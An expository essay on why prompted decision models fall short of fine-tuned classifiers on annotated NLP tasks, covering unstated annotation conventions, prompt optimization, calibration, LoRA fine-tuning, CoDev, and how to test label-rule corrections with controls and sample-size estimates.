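In November 2026, Marek Šuppa and Jaroslav Kopčan looked for missing rules across many tasks in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* They chose 24 papers from four language-processing conferences and used Jev, the commercial typed decision model, in place of the program that made each paper's predictions. They kept each paper's measure of success, and either kept its test data or rebuilt it as closely as they could. The questions they gave Jev quoted the papers' label definitions and contained no labelled examples. One paper had no comparable test set, and the other 23 supplied 46 test sets in total.

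Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 test sets, counting a score up to 0.5 points lower out of 100 as a match. These were all 8 of the test sets where the original method hadn't learned from the paper's labelled data, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. We would expect this if the labels contain information that the definitions leave out. Šuppa and Kopčan attributed each of the 34 shortfalls to one main cause.

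| Main cause | Test sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation convention that the label's name doesn't state | 18 | Types of implicit hate |
| Very large or opaque set of labels | 4 | 1,154 codes for problems with medical devices |
| Probabilities too coarse for the paper's method | 1 | Jev rounds to two decimals, so the right answer can get a probability of 0 |
| Other or unclear | 11 | How hard a medical sentence is to read |

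The figure of 18 is a judgment, because a language model drafted the causes and an author checked them. The paper lists high confidence for only five. A test set could count toward the 18 if its labels' meaning depended on the dataset's guidelines, which is true of almost any task with a codebook. It could also count if stating a convention in a rewritten question recovered accuracy, so that recovery can't independently confirm the diagnosis. The shares apply only to this sample, because the researchers chose the papers by hand and included 15 they expected to be hard.

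Three other typed decision models had trouble in the same places, scoring below the original method on all 17 convention test sets they were tested on. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found something similar when models rated texts on a scale. On all seven sets of ratings, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest unstated rating conventions as a possible reason but call this explanation exploratory. The explanation also doesn't fit one of their models, which matched 51.0% of the ratings exactly on one dataset, against 51.4% for the human reference.

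Better evidence that conventions exist comes from people who had only the written rules. Tai and Li describe a codebook for politicians' statements about European Union summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). Independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached about 0.43.

### The label "Incitement to Violence"

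Šuppa and Kopčan's main example is a set of 900 tweets that express hate indirectly, sorted into six categories. Jev labeled 85 of them "Incitement to Violence", while 150 have that gold label. Even if all 85 were correct, Jev would have missed 65 tweets, giving a recall of 85 / 150, or 57%.

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the tweets and the category definitions. It defines incitement to include displays of a group's unity and power, and praise for known hate groups and ideologies. One of its examples is the phrase "white brotherhood", which doesn't call for violence, so someone who knew only the label's name would probably not count it as incitement.

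The annotators had more information about each category than its name. ElSherief and colleagues considered the categories too subtle for crowd workers, so they trained three research assistants on seven practice batches and discussed disagreements after each batch. The assistants then reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.61 on 150 tweets, and 0.55 in a later check. Apart from these checks, each assistant labelled a separate share of the tweets, so many gold labels reflect one person's judgment.

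It is less clear whether Jev lacked the rule. Its task came from *SMARTER*, in which Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) trained language models to classify such posts and explain their answers. Their prompts define each label. Šuppa and Kopčan's protocol was to quote such definitions, but they also write that Jev made errors on conventions because it "sees only the label name". If the definition in Jev's question mentioned hate groups, Jev had the rule and failed to apply it, so adding the rule again would be the wrong repair.

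Two other results suggest that a missing rule wasn't the whole problem. Calibration, which adjusts how readily a classifier uses each label, raised Jev's F1 on these tweets from 41.9 to 50.3 using 400 labelled examples and no added rule. In a separate experiment, a language model rewrote the question using only the task definition, and the best version scored 53.2. SMARTER scored 60.0, though on a different sample of tweets. Clearer wording of the existing definition may therefore have closed more than half of the gap between 41.9 and 60.0, unless the model that rewrote the question already knew the dataset's conventions.

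Nghiem and colleagues sampled 150 posts for every label, so the figure of 150 doesn't show how common incitement is. In the full dataset, 20% of the implicitly hateful tweets have the incitement label. In the test set, 17% have it, but Jev used it for 9%.

### Adding and deleting the conventions

Šuppa and Kopčan also tested their explanation directly. They had used a search program and labelled examples to improve Jev's questions, and 20 of the resulting question sets stated conventions that the original questions lacked. A language model marked the 65 sentences that stated these conventions, and an author checked them. The researchers then added these sentences to the original questions and deleted them from the improved ones.

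| Change | Effect on score, in points | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions added to the original question | +1.7 | +0.2 to +3.9 | 0.024 |
| The same, with calibration before and after | +2.5 | +0.9 to +4.4 | 0.002 |
| Conventions deleted from the improved question | −1.3 | −2.9 to 0.0 | 0.092 |
| Conventions deleted, compared with deleting as much other text | −0.6 | −2.5 to +1.1 | 0.521 |

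The 2.5-point gain is evidence that stating conventions helps, and calibration can't explain the gain because both versions were calibrated. But all the improvements to the questions together added 14.4 points, so the stated conventions account for a small part of what Jev was missing. The gain was also uneven. Two question sets for one task, deciding whether a tweet supports a given target, gained more than 9 points each. Leaving out all three question sets for that task lowers the average gain to about 1.7 points.

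On the implicit hate tweets, the direct test doesn't clearly support the convention account. Adding the conventions changed the calibrated score by −0.8 points for one question set and +2.5 for the other, and deleting them from the second set raised its score by 3.7 points. None of these changes was significant. The convention sentences may have been about labels other than incitement.

For a task about the order of events in news stories, the original question already stated the convention that Jev should choose a specific order only if it was 80% confident that the writer intended one, and otherwise answer "vague". The improved question simply made "vague" the answer when the text doesn't give the order. The score rose from 54.4 to 62.4, partly because the improved version also adjusted Jev's answers using 400 labelled examples. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the original question's lower score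 with high confidence to an unstated convention, but the question did state the convention, so the problem may have been the wording.

The experiment compared deleting conventions with deleting other text, but it omitted an important control, which was adding irrelevant text to the original questions. Some of the 2.5 points could therefore come from the longer prompt. The researchers also measured the overall score instead of the errors that each convention should have fixed. However, the experiment may underestimate the value of a correct convention, because the language model inferred the conventions from examples, as in Gupta and colleagues' rules for confused labels, and some may have been wrong.

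### Repairs that use 500 labels

A project with labelled texts can also let a program or a model learn the missing rules from them. Šuppa and Kopčan compared several ways to do this on 13 tasks, using 500 training labels and a separate validation set to choose among versions. Their measure is

gap closed = (repaired score − Jev's initial score) / (original method's score − Jev's initial score)

The program optimized the questions in four rounds without changing Jev's weights. It asked Jev many versions of a question and fitted a logistic regression, a weighted formula that turns Jev's answers into a label. It then gave a language model the best questions and the worst errors, and the model generated 20 new versions.

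For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa on the same labels. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed.

| Repair | Median gap closed | Tasks on which it matched the original method | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | 23% | 0 of 13 | $0.04 |
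| Optimized questions | 72% | 3 of 13 | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 97% | 6 of 13 | 1.03 GPU-hours |

The optimized questions' lead over the encoders is less clear than it looks from the medians. With one task excluded because encoder training was unstable on it, the two methods' average scores were equivalent to within 2 points. LoRA's lead over the optimized questions, 3.7 points on average, is better established.

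Each of these repairs used more than 500 labels, because the validation sets added another 376 to 1,000. The researchers had also used eight of the tasks, including their test results, to develop the question search. On the five tasks they added afterwards by a fixed rule, the optimized questions again closed a median of 72% of the gap, but the figure ranged from 33% to 106%.

These results support the convention account in two ways. A few hundred labels were enough to recover most of the difference, so the labels must contain useful information that Jev's original questions didn't convey. The questions written for Jev also improved four other typed decision models by 14.6 to 20.3 points on average, after the researchers refitted the formula for each, so it's less likely that the questions only corrected a quirk of Jev's.

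But a model can also learn category frequencies, shortcuts and annotators' mistakes from the labels. In their swap test, Mishra and colleagues found that fine-tuning raises scores without reliably making models follow definitions more closely, so Qwen's 97% after LoRA fine-tuning doesn't show that it learned the rules in a form anyone could state.

The optimized questions have a similar problem, because the search keeps a question if its answers help the formula separate the labels, even when Jev's own answer is wrong. On the eight tasks used to develop the search, a third of the chosen question sets stated no new convention. When the researchers kept the questions but refitted the formula with 100 labels instead of 400, the median gap closed fell from 57% to 10% on the seven tasks whose questions included no labelled examples. Much of the improvement therefore depended on the fitted formula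 as well as on what the questions stated.

Putting examples straight into a prompt can even make classification worse. Nghiem and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 16 labelled posts per category from HateXplain, and its F1 fell from 0.50 to an average of 0.29. F1 ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 depending on which posts they chose.

### Local and global models

*Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) describes CoDev, an earlier way to choose examples for a correction. CoDev lets a person teach a classifier a concept such as "mentioning a religion doesn't make a sentence positive or negative". Careless examples can replace one misconception with another. If every added sentence about religion is neutral, the classifier may start to treat "I love Islam" as neutral too.

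CoDev trains two classifiers, a local model that learns only the concept and a global model that learns the whole task. A few examples are often enough for the local model because it only has to work on a narrow range of texts.

1. The person writes and labels a few sentences that involve the concept. The local model trains on these alone. The global model starts with only the original data and any concepts that people added earlier.
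2. GPT-3 writes similar sentences. Its prompt favours examples on which the two models disagree.
3. The person discards sentences that don't involve the concept and labels the rest. When the models disagree, the label shows which one needs correcting.
4. Both models train on the concept's labelled sentences, which the global model combines with its earlier data. The process repeats until they stop disagreeing on new sentences.
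5. When someone adds another concept, CoDev repeats the comparison for the earlier ones and asks for more labels if new disagreements appear.

In a pilot study, the user corrected the global model when it labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative, and the local model when it labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral. Both models can also be wrong in the same way, so CoDev occasionally has the user check sentences on which the models agree.

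To test whether CoDev avoids shortcuts, Khani and Ribeiro used product reviews containing "battery life" or "my skin". They began with ten misleading examples, in which every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative. They then added 50 more, which a highly accurate classifier labeled in place of a person.

| | Accuracy on reviews that fit the misleading pattern | Accuracy on all battery and skin reviews |
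|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| More examples with the same pattern | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoDev | 94.9% | 94.5% |

A tester who looked only at the first column would choose the extra examples, although they made the classifier worse on the full range of reviews. The local and original models disagreed about reviews that broke the pattern, which is how CoDev found them.

CoDev also seemed to do less damage to concepts the classifier had already learned than AdaTest, an earlier tool that also uses GPT-3. The researchers added a second concept and labelled 50 sentences on which the classifier's answer had changed. Adding the concept with CoDev's data had made 7 correct answers wrong, compared with 24 with AdaTest's data. For another pair of concepts, the figures were 9 and 18. CoDev had an advantage in this comparison because it started with the examples AdaTest had collected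 and then added more.

Choosing examples by disagreement may not be much better than simpler methods. In a test with two concepts from natural language inference, the researchers selected texts from an existing collection instead of generating them. Average accuracy was 91.9% when they used CoDev to choose texts by disagreement, 91.6% when they chose the texts on which the classifier was least confident, and 89.6% when they chose texts at random.

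The pilot study had only four users, but all of them eventually reached sentences they couldn't confidently label. More training can't fix such cases until someone decides what the concept should include. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) addresses that decision by directing experts' effort to places where language models disagree. A language model then uses the experts' answers to revise the codebook entry. Annotators can read and dispute the resulting written rule, whereas CoDev leaves the concept in examples and weights. However, the method wouldn't direct experts to a misconception that all the models share.

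### Checking a correction

Any correction should be tested on texts that were not used to design it. These should include new cases of the suspected error, similar texts that fall just outside the rule, texts with neighbouring labels, and texts that the classifier classified correctly before the correction.

Suppose a project counts strikes as protests but gives threatened strikes the label "threat". Its classifier misses most strikes, so a tester adds the sentence "Labour strikes count as protests, even if nobody marches" to the prompt. For comparison, the tester runs the original prompt with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The invented results below show how many of 100 reports of each kind received the label "protest".

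| Kind of report | Correct label | Original prompt | Rule added | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reports of strikes | Protest | 12 | 84 | 15 |
| Wage disputes without a strike | Neither protest nor threat | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Strikes that a union has only threatened | Threat | 6 | 58 | 7 |
| Demonstrations it labelled correctly before | Protest | 99 | 97 | 98 |

The classifier found 72 more strikes with the rule and 3 more with the irrelevant sentence. This is good evidence that it had been missing the rule. But the classifier now treats most threatened strikes as protests. The tester could limit the rule to strikes that have begun, and would then need new reports to test the revised rule.

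A total score could easily hide this new error. In a collection of 1,000 reports with 40 strikes, 10 threatened strikes and 160 demonstrations, the added rule would find about 29 more strikes, mislabel about 5 more threats and miss about 3 more demonstrations. Accuracy would rise by about 2 points despite the new misconception.

One irrelevant sentence may have an effect of its own, so it is better to try several. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) compared detailed instructions with a slightly longer generic prompt, then repeated the comparison with five paraphrases of that prompt. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a random-text control for studies of how examples in a prompt change a model's internal activations. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of the examples' content from that of a longer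 prompt. Likewise, if the correction to a label consists of training examples instead of a sentence, the control should be the same number of examples chosen at random.

The tester should also run the original prompt twice. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) changed. A correction that changes only 3% of the labels may therefore have had no effect.

Tai and Li give a real example of effects on neighbouring labels. Using the Pakistan codebook, Llama-3.3-70B often labelled reports as assassinations when they belonged under "other". The entry for assassination allowed the label when "a body is found with bullet wounds", without requiring evidence that anyone had singled out the victim. Tai and Li added that requirement and made the conditions for "other" more explicit. They designed both changes using 573 reports and tested them on 1,045 different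 ones.

| Label | F1 with the original codebook | F1 with the revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Other (revised) | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| Assassination (revised) | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Riot (not revised) | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| Average of all 12 labels | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The gains for "other" and "riot" were larger than chance would explain, but the average hardly moved, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the revision had failed. Recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26, or about six fewer correct answers out of 78. Tai and Li had already found inconsistent gold labels in that category, so some of those answers may not be real errors.

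A correction designed for one model can make another perform worse. In the codebook about European Union summits, a revision that addressed Gemma-4-31B's errors raised Gemma's F1 for "credit-sharing" by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. Researchers should therefore test each correction with the classifier they plan to use.

Tai and Li also give a simple way to estimate how many texts a test needs. Suppose a correction fixes d errors among n texts with a given gold label and creates no new ones. The share of correct answers rises by d / n, with a standard error of about √d / n. The improvement divided by its standard error is therefore √d. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% level, this ratio must be about 2.8, so d must be about 8. If a proportion p of the texts contain the error and the correction fixes all of them, the test needs

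n ≈ 8 / p

Testing whether a correction fixes an error that affects 8% of a label's texts would take about 100 texts with that label. It would take more if the correction fixes only some of the errors or creates new ones.

### Higher scores and corrected concepts

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier's concept of a label has changed in the right way, because calibration alone can raise accuracy. If a classifier gives strikes a protest score slightly below its cut-off, lowering the cut-off will make it correctly label them as protests. But it will also label any other report with a similar score as a protest, so it may still not distinguish strikes from other news about work.

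Correcting the concept should make the classifier's answers change more selectively, which minimal pairs can test. The answer should change when an edit turns a wage dispute into a strike, but not when the edit changes only the company's name. With a prompted classifier, reversing the new rule should also reverse the labels.

A classifier that follows the new rule may still have the wrong concept, because the rule may be wrong. Someone who writes rules to match the gold labels can build the annotators' mistakes into the rules. Tai and Li warn that a higher score on new texts shows only that the revised codebook helps the model reproduce those labels. They suggest having people apply the original and revised codebooks independently, to see whether the revision also helps them agree. Subject specialists would still have to decide whether the rule describes the concept the project is meant to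 measure.
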